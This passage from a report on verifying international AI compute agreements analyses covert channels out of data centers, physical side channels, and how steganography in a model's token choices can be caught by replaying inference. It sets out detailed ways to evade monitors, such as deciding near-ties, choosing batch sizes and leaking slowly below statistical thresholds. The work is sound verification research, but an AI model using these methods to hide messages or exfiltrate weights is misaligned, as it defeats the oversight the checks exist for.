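| 100 kbit/s | 540 million | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| 40 Mbit/s | 216 billion | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |

Compression matters most in the middle of this range. At 100 kbit/s, sending out an uncompressed model would take so long that newer models might make it obsolete before the transfer finished. Sending a compressed copy would take two months, though the thief would need chips elsewhere to repair it. Scher and Thiergart think text can likely be compressed to less than 1 bit per token, in which case 1 kbit/s would carry more than 86 million tokens a day.

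The verifier also has to specify which boundary the limit applies to. A cluster of 200,000 chips contains about 780 pods of 256. If each pod could leak 1 kbit/s past its own tap, and each sent a different part of the same model, they could get an uncompressed 1 TB copy out in about four months. With a limit of 1 kbit/s for the whole site, the same copy would take about 250 years.

How much delay is enough also depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart note that if exchanging gradients took ten hours, this might be enough to discourage a training run spread over several pods, but a model that can be stolen in ten hours is poorly protected. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as one of its measures against weight theft.

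If a verifier limits the whole site to 1 kbit/s, stealing weights becomes impractical. The prover also can't secretly serve a forbidden model to many people, because 62 tokens per second is enough for only a handful of users at a time. Sending a single 1 MB image would take more than two hours.

The same limit still allows a lot of covert inference if the results are short. One of the banned uses that Cankaya gives as an example is a covert influence campaign. At 50 tokens per post, 1 kbit/s would carry more than 100,000 posts a day. Other uses need far less data, such as a pod of 256 chips spending a whole day on one military or scientific problem. At the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for each chip, the pod would produce about 44 billion tokens of intermediate reasoning, all of which could stay inside. A yes-or-no answer would need only one bit. A conclusion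 of 1,000 tokens would take 16 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s, or less than five hours at the 1 bit per second that the Department of Defense would have accepted.

Reducing covert bandwidth further therefore brings diminishing returns. Going from 40 Mbit/s to 1 kbit/s lengthens the theft of a model from days to centuries, but going from 1 kbit/s to 1 bit per second only delays a short answer by a few hours. Cankaya and colleagues similarly expect the remaining risk to come from covert computation inside the data center, with a very small signal carrying the result out. They think the defense has to include checks on how the chips spend their time. Nobody has yet established how much harm a prover could do this way. Cankaya says it is still an open problem which covert uses are practical at which bandwidth, and suggests that a red team (specialists who play the attacker) should try to run undeclared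 work at a significant scale and get the results out.

### Inputs, and results that stay inside

Most covert workloads need data from outside the data center before they can produce anything useful. A military planner has to send a question and perhaps recent intelligence. An operator serving an unapproved model trained elsewhere has to bring in its weights. Inbound data therefore gives the verifier a second place to intervene, because a model that receives no new questions can only carry out work planned in advance.

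But incoming traffic is harder to clean than outgoing traffic. The verifier can recompute a model's answer from the prompt, but it can't recompute the prompt, because customers write whatever they like and attach images and other files. Almost any of this could contain a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues give no upper limit for covert bandwidth into the data center. They suggest that a device at the boundary could rewrite prompts and files while preserving their meaning, but this might make the service worse, and they leave it to future research.

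A cluster of 200,000 chips would receive about 130 MB of prompts per second, based on Scher and Thiergart's upper estimate of 85 KB per second for each pod of 128 chips. If hidden data made up only 1% of that, 1 TB could enter in about nine days. A short instruction would be much harder to exclude, since 1,000 tokens are only 2 KB. A strict limit on covert bandwidth in both directions would still be useful because it would keep out large unapproved models and large collections of training data. It would not help against data already in the building when monitoring began, which is one reason to inspect or erase storage when the taps are installed.

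Some results never need to cross the boundary. An operator could use covert inference to produce training examples and then feed them into a permitted training run in the same data center. Only the approved model's answers would eventually leave, and the verifier could replay them successfully because the declared model did produce them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that generating training examples will one day take up most of the computation in training.

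The government could also keep a covertly trained model on the data center's own disks, sending no data out while the taps were in place. If it later withdrew from the agreement and removed the taps, it could use the model immediately.

To catch the first of these cases, the verifier needs to know where a declared model's training data came from. One rule Cankaya suggests for an agreement would help by requiring developers to commit to every saved copy of a model and to the training data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors could then ask the prover to account for any data that no declared workload produced and no recorded traffic brought in.

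## What remains possible when only the outside links are tapped?

Replay can expose a message hidden in an answer, but not one hidden in the exact time at which data left the building, because replay can't show when the data should have left. The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the outside links therefore removes these timing signals in addition to hashing the traffic.

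### How the gateway works

Customers' requests reach the data center encrypted. A computer at the edge decrypts them, and the gateway sits just behind it, where the traffic is readable. Some operators also encrypt traffic inside the building. The gateway then hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys so that the checking facility can decrypt the data later. A prover that chose the keys alone could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate them together. The gateway would probably consist of many devices, perhaps one per pod, because a single device would need too much memory to track every connection.

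Data cross the network in packets. A packet's payload is its content, such as part of an answer, and its headers contain the addresses and numbers needed to deliver it. Some header fields can take almost any value. For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number for its own end. A customer's computer could send one bit per connection by choosing between two port numbers, which at 1,000 connections a second is about 10 megabytes a day. Connections that start inside the data center can typically use any of about 28,000 port numbers, so each connection could carry nearly 15 bits.

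The gateway's first stage is an active warden, a device that rewrites and re-times traffic to remove covert channels. It sets padding, the filler in short packets, to zero. It replaces port numbers, and the number from which a connection starts counting its data, with random numbers instead of zeros, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack the connection. To translate later packets, the warden keeps a table of the original numbers, which takes about 200 bytes per connection.

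Whoever supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides produce them jointly with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a string of random bits and commits to it with a hash. The devices reveal their strings only after both have committed. The result has a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit to its string before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and the warden has to use them in order. Both sides watch the warden's output through passive splitters and can check that it used the right number each time.

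The gaps between packets can also carry a message. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites a maximum of about 82 kilobits per second on a 1-gigabit-per-second link. To remove such a message, the warden collects packets for a short time, such as 10 milliseconds, and then releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed. This requires converting the light to an electrical signal and back, which also destroys any message in the light's wavelength or polarization. The delay hardly matters to customers, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

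Another processor hashes the payloads in groups of packets. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and identify each token sent by its hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend either sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing more packets together. But very large groups are impractical, because the checking facility has to recompute everything that a challenged hash covers. The prover's copy of a year of answers from 100,000 chips at full use would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the data center's cost. This estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes no compression and the most wasteful packaging.

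The prover can check the content of the hashes from its own copy, but the verifier's hash processor could still leak secrets through the timing of the hashes or the properties of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a second re-timing device, which the prover controls, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed them. The prover can also place splitters before and after the warden to confirm that it doesn't alter the content of the traffic. With these cross-checks, neither side has to trust the other's chips. But Cankaya's system overview leaves open how the gateway could securely raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree.

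So far the gateway exists only as a simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A typical link at the edge of a data center is about 2,500 times faster. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, because researchers at Rice University have already built an active warden for 100-gigabit-per-second links from a programmable network switch. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) also uses a programmable network device to address covert channels, as part of a system for processing untrusted data. The Rice warden, however, depends on everyone trusting whoever runs it. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a warden whose logic is wired into a configurable chip, and nobody has built one. The gateway would also have to be very reliable, since all traffic passes through it. Cankaya estimates in his April note that a pod of 256 chips could earn $100,000 a day, which the operator would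 lose if the gateway cut the pod off.

### What still gets through

Re-timing removes the gaps between packets, but the prover can still decide how many packets to send in each 10-millisecond window. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, a window has room for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The choice of how many to send therefore conveys about 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kbit/s at 100 windows a second. A data center of 200,000 chips would need about six such links for its customer traffic, based on Cankaya's estimate of 600 gigabits per second, so the packet counts could carry about 11 kbit/s across all the links.

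The order of the packets could carry far more. Earlier research on covert timing mostly considered a single connection, but the prover controls all the connections that leave the data center and can interleave their packets. Cankaya and colleagues say this channel's capacity is potentially very high but don't give a figure. Counting the possible orders gives a rough idea. Ten packets from ten connections can leave in about 3.6 million different orders, which is nearly 22 bits and more than the packet count can carry. A thousand packets from a thousand connections would carry about 8,500 bits. Sending one such batch every 10 milliseconds would carry about 850 kbit/s.

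To close both channels, the warden would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window and choose the order of the connections itself. The prover could then send a message only by choosing when to open or close connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to reduce the covert bandwidth substantially, but again give no figure. The remaining bandwidth could still be significant. Cankaya assumes in his April note that a cluster of 100,000 chips handles 10,000 requests a second. If each request used its own connection and the prover could choose between two moments to close it, the channel would carry one bit per request, or 10 kbit/s. The two sides would therefore also need a rule for when connections close.

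A prover can also send hidden data by faking hardware failures, but much more slowly. A hardware failure cuts an answer short, and the verifier can't easily tell whether the failure was real. Meta's experience in training Llama 3 suggests one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day for 200,000 chips. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point at which it breaks off conveys at most 13 bits, so the daily total is about 1 kilobit, or fewer than 80 tokens. The failure rate is only a rough guide because it comes from training, and Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable data for inference. A prover that faked many more failures could send more, but the verifier could notice the unusual rate in the records. The warden could also break off some answers at random to obscure the signal, though customers would notice the worse service.

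The gateway doesn't alter payloads, and some contain values that no replay can reproduce, such as chip temperatures, fan speeds and precise timestamps. A prover could hide data in these values. The capacity of this channel is the number of bits the prover can freely choose in each report multiplied by the number of reports per second. If 200,000 chips each reported their temperature once a second, with one such bit per reading, the channel would carry 200 kbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to the rules of the agreement to limit these reports, for example by allowing only rounded averages or one report an hour. Violations would be easy to detect because the gateway has hashed every report.

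In April, Cankaya guessed that such measures could reduce covert bandwidth through the outside taps to around 100 bits per second. He described his figures as informed guesses at best, and called their accuracy the most important unknown in judging whether outside taps are enough. The guess looks optimistic, because at 10,000 requests a second it allows only one covert bit per hundred requests. It also requires replays of the model's answers to be exact. Otherwise, the prover could hide 40 Mbit/s in the answers themselves, far more than in the other channels combined.

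Cankaya also had no data on edge traffic other than prompts and answers. Ideally, the verifier could explain every outgoing bit from the incoming traffic and the declared workloads, and Cankaya asks network engineers how feasible this requirement is. Each exception an operator needs would add to the covert bandwidth.

### Instructions can still come in

The warden cleans headers and timing in both directions, but customers' prompts and files pass through unchanged. Cankaya lists prompts, uploaded files and administrative traffic as possible ways to send instructions to a covert workload. Replay would not reveal these instructions. The approved model would answer the prompt as usual, and the checking facility would get the same answer, even if other software in the data center had also found an instruction in the prompt.

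Rewriting inputs to remove hidden messages would be easier for images than for text. Cankaya mentions published methods that add barely visible noise to images. For text, even a small change in wording can change the answer a customer gets, and rewriting source code could break it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest first finding out how harmful covert workloads with very small outputs could be, as this would determine whether cleaning the inputs is worthwhile.

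With the current gateway, the prover can easily send instructions in but get only a little information out, so covert workloads can still start and run as long as their results are small or stay inside.

### Covert work with small or internal results

Cankaya and colleagues also argue that outside taps could rule out covert computation indirectly. If enough challenges confirm the declared workloads, the prover wouldn't have had the time or free chips to run anything else. This works only if the declared workloads nearly fill the data center, and the tap doesn't measure how busy the chips are. If 1% of 200,000 chips were secretly available, they could generate about 350 billion tokens a day at the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for each chip. Ruling this out would require other evidence, such as power readings, memory checks or taps on internal links.

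The next table shows what a verifier could expect from outside taps if it managed to limit covert bandwidth out of the whole site to 1 kbit/s and had also dealt with messages hidden in the model's answers. The transfer times follow from the data sizes in the previous section.

| Workload | What the limit prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining | Exporting a 1 TB model, which would take 250 years | Training the model and using it inside the building |
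| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Exporting 1 GB of trained weights in less than three months | Using the improved model inside, or exporting the weights slowly |
| Serving an unapproved model | Serving more than a handful of users at a time | Bringing in the model through prompts and files, then answering a few important questions |
| Approved model, banned purpose | Exporting long results quickly | Exporting a 1,000-token conclusion in 16 seconds |
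| Removing weights | Exporting a compressed 1 TB model in less than 16 years | Exporting much smaller models |

Outside taps would therefore do little to enforce a ban on training, because the training itself breaks the ban, wherever the model ends up.

The share of a cluster's output that leaks is a poor measure of harm, since a prover would keep the intermediate reasoning inside and send out only the conclusion. Cankaya's April note includes a threshold based on this share, though he calls the threat model somewhat arbitrary. For a cluster that produces 100 million tokens per second, he calculates that exporting 0.1% of the output would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s, and exporting 0.01% would take a tenth of that. A leak of 1 kbit/s is negligible by this measure, at less than a millionth of the output.

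### Paths around the gateway

All of these limits depend on the gateway being the only way for data to leave. Chips emit radio waves, draw power through cables and share cooling water with nearby hardware, and each of these can carry information past a tap. In April, Cankaya considered the risk negligible if the data center had some basic defenses. The fastest example he gave was radio emission from memory chips, at about 1 kbit/s over 3 metres.

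A month later, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) was much less reassuring. Cankaya wrote this survey too, for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It includes a demonstration in which radio emissions from ordinary memory carried data at 300 kbit/s at very close range, and at 100 kbit/s through 15 centimetres of concrete. Such a large revision within weeks suggests other figures in the survey may also change. The table lists the main kinds of leakage.

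| Kind of leakage | Rate reported by MIRI | Needs hidden hardware in or near the servers? | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from memory chips | 100–300 kbit/s, demonstrated | No | Metal enclosure, jamming, radio sensors |
| Electrical signals in power cables | 1 kbit/s demonstrated with software alone; several Mbit/s with added devices | Only for the higher rate | Filters, jamming |
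| Ultrasound through air | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 metres, demonstrated | Yes | Enclosure, sound sensors, inspection |
| Ultrasound through solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 centimetres of steel, demonstrated | Yes | Gaps between racks, vibration isolation |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mbit/s through layers of steel and water, demonstrated | Yes | A break in the column of water |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s, estimated | Yes | Grounding |
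| Unmonitored signals in optical fiber | Several Mbit/s, estimated | Yes | Converting the light at the boundary, inspection |
| Magnetic fields | Up to 100 bits per second, demonstrated | Not for the slowest signals | None, because the rate is so low |

Ultrasound through steel is faster, but MIRI gives priority to radio waves and power cables because a prover could use them without hiding special equipment that an inspector might find. This argument is stronger for radio than for power cables, where software alone has achieved only 1 kbit/s. To get several Mbit/s through a power cable, the prover would need extra devices, as it would for ultrasound.

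MIRI also counts unauthorized access, such as smuggling out a flash drive, which only guards and access controls can prevent.

### Making the signal too weak to use

The proposed defenses rely on a law of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. It gives the maximum rate *C* at which a channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. The verifier can reduce *C* by weakening the signal or adding noise. Suppose the prover can use a band of 1 gigahertz and the verifier wants to limit *C* to 1 kbit/s. Then log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) can be at most one millionth, so the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

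MIRI would combine several inexpensive measures to limit hidden radio transmissions from the pods. A sheet-metal enclosure around each pod weakens outgoing radio signals. A jammer inside the enclosure adds noise that the prover can't predict, and the metal keeps the jamming from affecting others outside. Sensors monitor for unexpected signals, so the prover must transmit weakly or risk detection. The sensors can operate during brief pauses in the jamming, or they can receive a copy of the jamming signal and subtract it. Ordinary radio equipment has already reduced such noise by a factor of about 8,000 through subtraction. Some enclosures that meet a US National Security Agency standard weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion, but that standard is hard to reach for AI racks because they need openings for air, water, power and fiber.

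Power cables are harder to secure because a filter has to let the electricity through, and commercial filters also let through some higher frequencies. MIRI calculates that this could allow 10 to 66 kbit/s to leak through each cable. A pod with 64 cables could then leak between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s. Jamming combined with sensors might reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, but at 20 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry about 1.3 kbit/s in total.

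The verifier could receive all light from optical fibers at the edge of the enclosure and send the data on with its own equipment. A pod used only for inference would need a handful of transceivers, the devices that convert between light and electrical signals. A pod used for pretraining has far more high-speed links and would need hundreds, which would cost several percent as much as its servers. Most of the other measures are simple. Racks that don't touch each other can't pass vibrations directly, and water that falls freely into a tank interrupts sound and electrical signals. MIRI also suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if someone tunneled under the building and drilled upward.

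MIRI estimates that materials for a pod of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now make the power filters in small numbers and largely by hand. The estimate doesn't include guards or inspections, and thorough inspections could cost much more than the equipment because inspectors might have to take servers apart or destroy them to find hidden devices. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten racks would cost $40 million. If the prover had tampered with one rack in a hundred, a random sample of ten would include a tampered rack only about 10% of the time. MIRI suggests examining cheaper components selectively, and hopes that a prover who doesn't know what inspectors can find will be reluctant to risk tampering. But the survey leaves open whether inspectors or attackers would have the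 advantage in the end.

### Why the target isn't zero

MIRI aims to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second per rack or pod because stopping all leakage would be far more expensive. Very slow signals are also the hardest to block. Low-frequency magnetic fields, for example, can pass through metal enclosures, but they carry so little data that MIRI doesn't try to stop them. At 5 kbit/s, copying a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take more than three years. MIRI considers such rates useless for ordinary training across several pods and nearly useless for secretly spreading inference across them, especially if the verifier also wipes the chips' memory periodically.

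That reasoning doesn't cover a pod that works alone and sends out a short result. The limit also applies to each pod separately, so leaks could add up. A data center of 200,000 chips would have about 350 of the 576-chip pods that MIRI describes. If every pod leaked 5 kbit/s and the signals also got out of the building, a 1 TB model could leak out in less than two months. The verifier would therefore still need a separate limit for the whole building.

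A new data center could be built with much stronger isolation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strict internal partitions and links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology. But their outside connections are limited, their software is fixed and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. They are also meant to protect models from thieves, whereas a treaty verifier has to worry about the operator. A treaty that covers existing commercial data centers would still depend on retrofitted defenses.

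Some components of those defenses have a long record in other settings, but nobody has built the proposed enclosure, with its jammers, sensors and filters, around a working pod and tested it as a system. MIRI's conclusions come from a three-week research project, and several of the capacity figures are the survey's own estimates. People who attack such systems professionally also need to scrutinize the claim that the list of channels is complete, and MIRI invites them to. Before relying on the design, the parties to an agreement would have to build a prototype and let a red team try to get data out.

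If an agreement had to take effect quickly, MIRI would first defend against the channels that need no hidden hardware, then add the other defenses as manufacturers increased production. Until then, a prover who had already hidden a transmitter in its servers could send data around the gateway at far more than a few kilobits per second. The verifier would have to rely on inspectors to find the transmitter, or on evidence from inside the data center that the chips were doing undeclared work.

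## How much can be hidden in a model's own outputs?

The gateway rewrites headers and re-times packets, but it doesn't change the text of an answer. That text can carry a hidden message too, because a model can usually continue a sentence in more than one acceptable way.

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "large" and "big" each have a probability of one half, a prover can send one bit by deliberately choosing between them, and the reader still sees an ordinary sentence. Choosing among four equally likely tokens would send two bits. Hiding messages in ordinary-looking content like this is called steganography. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the best methods for language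 models can hide almost as much information as there is randomness in the text.

A tap can hash every token of such an answer, but the hashes don't show whether the draw was random. Looking for odd text doesn't help much either. Rinberg and colleagues consider filters that flag unusual patterns or text that another model rates as unlikely, and they think a capable attacker could evade both by using only likely words. They also cite a proof that, if basic cryptography works, messages can be hidden in a way that triggers any given practical filter hardly more often than honest text does. The verifier therefore has to reduce the number of answers that could pass as honest.

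### Repeating the random draw

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the prover has to record the seed, the verifier can repeat the draw.

Many inference programs draw a token by adding a random number to each score and picking the highest total. The chosen token is the one with the largest value of

*ℓ* + *T* × *g*,

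where *ℓ* is the token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. Suppose that *T* is 1, "large" has a score of 2.0 and "big" has a score of 1.9. If the seed gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and the model has to write "big". A prover who writes "large" has broken the rule, even though "large" was the likelier word.

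The prover must not be free to choose the seed. Otherwise it could try many seeds and keep one whose answer carried its message, and the replay would still match. The two sides could generate the seeds jointly, as they do for the gateway's random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed, which limits the time it has to search for such an answer.

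If the verifier could reproduce the scores exactly, only one answer would be possible. But AI chips round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the software, the type of chip and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random draw, and gave 80 different answers.

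These errors rarely matter when one token is well ahead, but they can reverse a near-tie, such as totals of 2.6000 and 2.5999. One different token then changes everything after it. To avoid this, the verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together instead of generating a new answer. It then checks which token the model should have chosen at each position, given the recorded text before it. The model can process all positions at once, which Rinberg and colleagues put at typically three to ten times the speed of generating the answer.

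### How much freedom the seed leaves

Rinberg and colleagues designed their method for an AI company whose inference server has been hacked. The attacker tries to smuggle out the model's weights in answers to customers, and a separate server replays a random sample of the logged answers. The company trusts its own logs and replay server, but a treaty verifier can't trust the prover's, so it would need the hashes and the checking facility instead.

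For each token, the method estimates the probability that small numerical errors led to its selection under the recorded seed. If the probability is high enough, the token is classed as safe. Otherwise, it is classed as suspicious if the model ranked it near the top (among the first eight in the main results) and dangerous if the model ranked it lower. The method then calculates the most that any attacker could send. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at a position, the attacker can send log₂ *n* bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. A suspicious token counts as three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3.

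The experiments covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Numerical errors left a choice of token at only about 2% of positions. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the tokens' theoretical information capacity to hide data.

The paper gives two different figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the method flags: below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. At 0.01%, about one in twenty honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, while at 1% almost all of them would. Cankaya and colleagues use 0.01%.

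### Where the 40 Mbit/s comes from

Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice among all of them would carry log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues take 0.5% of this, which is 0.085 bits, and round it up to 0.1 bits per token. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and that the cluster has 200,000 chips:

0.1 bits × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second.

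Without the rounding, the result would be 34 Mbit/s.

Cankaya and colleagues describe the estimate as a worst case. It applies a measurement on one fairly small model to an entire data center. It also assumes that every chip runs at full capacity, that the operator controls all the answers, and that accomplices can collect them. If accomplices received only a tenth of the answers, the rate would fall to 4 Mbit/s.

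Some of the other choices also make the estimate too high. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and nobody has shown a method of hiding data that reaches it. If a prover could choose between two options for 2% of tokens, it could send at most 0.02 bits per token, or 8 Mbit/s for the cluster. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit of about this size, but only under extra assumptions, including that the recipient doesn't know the seed.

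However, Rinberg and colleagues used ordinary prompts. They acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts and settings that produce more near-ties, and they leave open how many more. This matters more under a treaty than when a company has been hacked, because the prover could send its own data center as many prompts as it liked.

The seed may also help less than it appears to. Rinberg and colleagues say their method slows an attacker by a factor of more than 200, but they compare it with an attacker who can send any token, whose output would be gibberish. If Scher and Thiergart are right that text can be compressed to less than 1 bit per token, natural-looking text couldn't hide more than 1 bit per token even without a replay. Reducing this to 0.1 bits would be at most a tenfold improvement.

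### Messages too faint for a single answer

A patient prover could deviate so rarely that no single answer looks wrong. The verifier then has to combine evidence from many answers.

Karvonen and colleagues do this for a related problem, checking whether a company runs the model it advertises. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token's total fell short of the winning total and averages this over many tokens. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. Five configurations were honest, including some with different chips or software, and four contained a deliberate fault. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest replays.

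With 300 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%, the method almost always detected models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. KV cache compression was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The most relevant test for hidden messages simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random between the top two candidates. A prover who made these picks on purpose could send at most 0.01 bits per token, which would still be 4 Mbit/s for the 200,000-chip cluster. When the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the bug. But when the honest baseline included several types of chip, the average score failed to detect it for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations restored good detection.

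Karvonen and colleagues also propose recording a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations, which reveals the use of 4-bit weights within two tokens. The fingerprint is less useful against steganography because it shows only that the model processed a text. A prover could write any text, run it through the model and record a valid fingerprint.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents the most direct test of slow leaks. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer in which the wrong token was chosen over a clear winner, which rounding can hardly explain, and falls slightly after an answer without such a mismatch. For honest traffic, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. With another 0.5%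 allowed for calibration errors, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

A simpler rule shows why this is necessary. The researchers also tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, and this flagged nearly every honest sequence of 250 answers. (The rule was their own, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results.)

Their method caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can avoid detection for longer by deviating only in near-ties, where honest errors also occur. A prover under a treaty would normally know the seed, because its own chips make the draw. The table shows the fastest leak of this kind tested on each model. The cluster rates are based on the same assumptions as the 40 Mbit/s estimate.

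| Model | Honest tokens that fail to match | Hidden bits per token | Rate for 200,000 chips | Leaks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 14 Mbit/s | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 19 Mbit/s | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 19 Mbit/s | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 12 Mbit/s | 0% |

The 40 Mbit/s estimate is based on the last model. At 12 Mbit/s, a 1 TB model could leave the data center in about eight days. A treaty verifier could replay far more than 250 answers and might eventually detect the leak, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did not test longer sequences. The prover could also respond by leaking more slowly.

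Leaks were hardest to detect in the two models that had the most mismatches when run honestly. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. The paper treats this noise as a property of the model and its software together. A prover therefore has a reason to prefer noisy software, because a statistical check calibrated on that software would tolerate more hidden data.

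### Making the replay exact

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this noise isn't random. The order of additions follows fixed rules, so a verifier who knows the hardware, the software and the batch size can reproduce every rounding error. Real randomness arises only from atomic operations, in which parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

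He used unmodified copies of popular inference programs to run models from several families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and GLM, on rented Nvidia chips. When he kept the conditions fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where he traced the differences to particular routines that used atomic operations. For one such model, switching to another routine made the results reproducible.

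He then wrote a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic on ordinary processors. He tested it mostly on individual blocks of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights and 36 layers, but also on the whole model. In a test of the attention block, the most complicated part, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. The feed-forward block matched on four types of Nvidia chip.

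For such a replay, the prover has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the chips used
- how it divided the model among chips, separately for reading the prompt and writing the answer
- the versions of all software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step

The verifier also needs the seed and the temperature. Only the batch size changes constantly, and it adds just one number per step. (If the chips read some prompts while writing other answers, the prover also has to record which requests were at which stage, and how long each text was.)

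The amount of hardware needed seems manageable. Cankaya calculates from the number of operations alone that about three server processors could replay 3,200 requests a day for a large model. He expects the imitation to increase this at least tenfold, to about 30 processors or more.

If the replay is exact, any difference in an answer counts as a failure, and the prover can't blame rounding, only rarer causes such as a faulty chip. Exact replay would therefore prevent the prover from hiding data in differences that the verifier would otherwise accept as rounding errors.

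The prover could still choose batch sizes to decide near-ties, since batch size affects rounding. The resulting outputs would pass an exact replay. Some newer software prevents this by giving the same result at every batch size, but that also removes useful evidence. A covert request processed in the same batch as declared ones can change their rounding errors, which would expose a false batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results reveal this. Even then the evidence would have gaps, because in his tests batch size stopped affecting how the chips processed prompts above about 4,000 tokens.

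An exact replay also doesn't show why the model produced its output. If a declared prompt included the result of a covert workload, the approved model could repeat that result in its answer, and the replay would still match. The verifier therefore has to trace each prompt to recorded incoming traffic or to another declared workload.

### Can real data centers be this predictable?

Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact replay works when the model, software and chips stay the same. But they expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use several types of chip, custom routines and different inference programs.

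Cankaya answers that each prover only has to record the software it used, so the whole industry doesn't need to use the same software. He also cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reports that its V4 models run on software that gives reproducible outputs regardless of batch size, with little overhead. An earlier attempt by Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%.

This answer is stronger for a treaty than for a customer comparing several companies, because a treaty can require records that a customer would never get. It still requires a lot of engineering. Cankaya's imitation program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. He found that several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when he reran them on real chips, and he expects to need no new kinds of arithmetic to extend the program to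 them. But each major software update could require more work. In one comparison, a newer version of Nvidia's software changed a model's intermediate results by 1 to 5%.

The verifier could replay the work on the same type of chip instead of imitating the chips. Cankaya's system overview allows this even if the verifier doesn't trust that chip.

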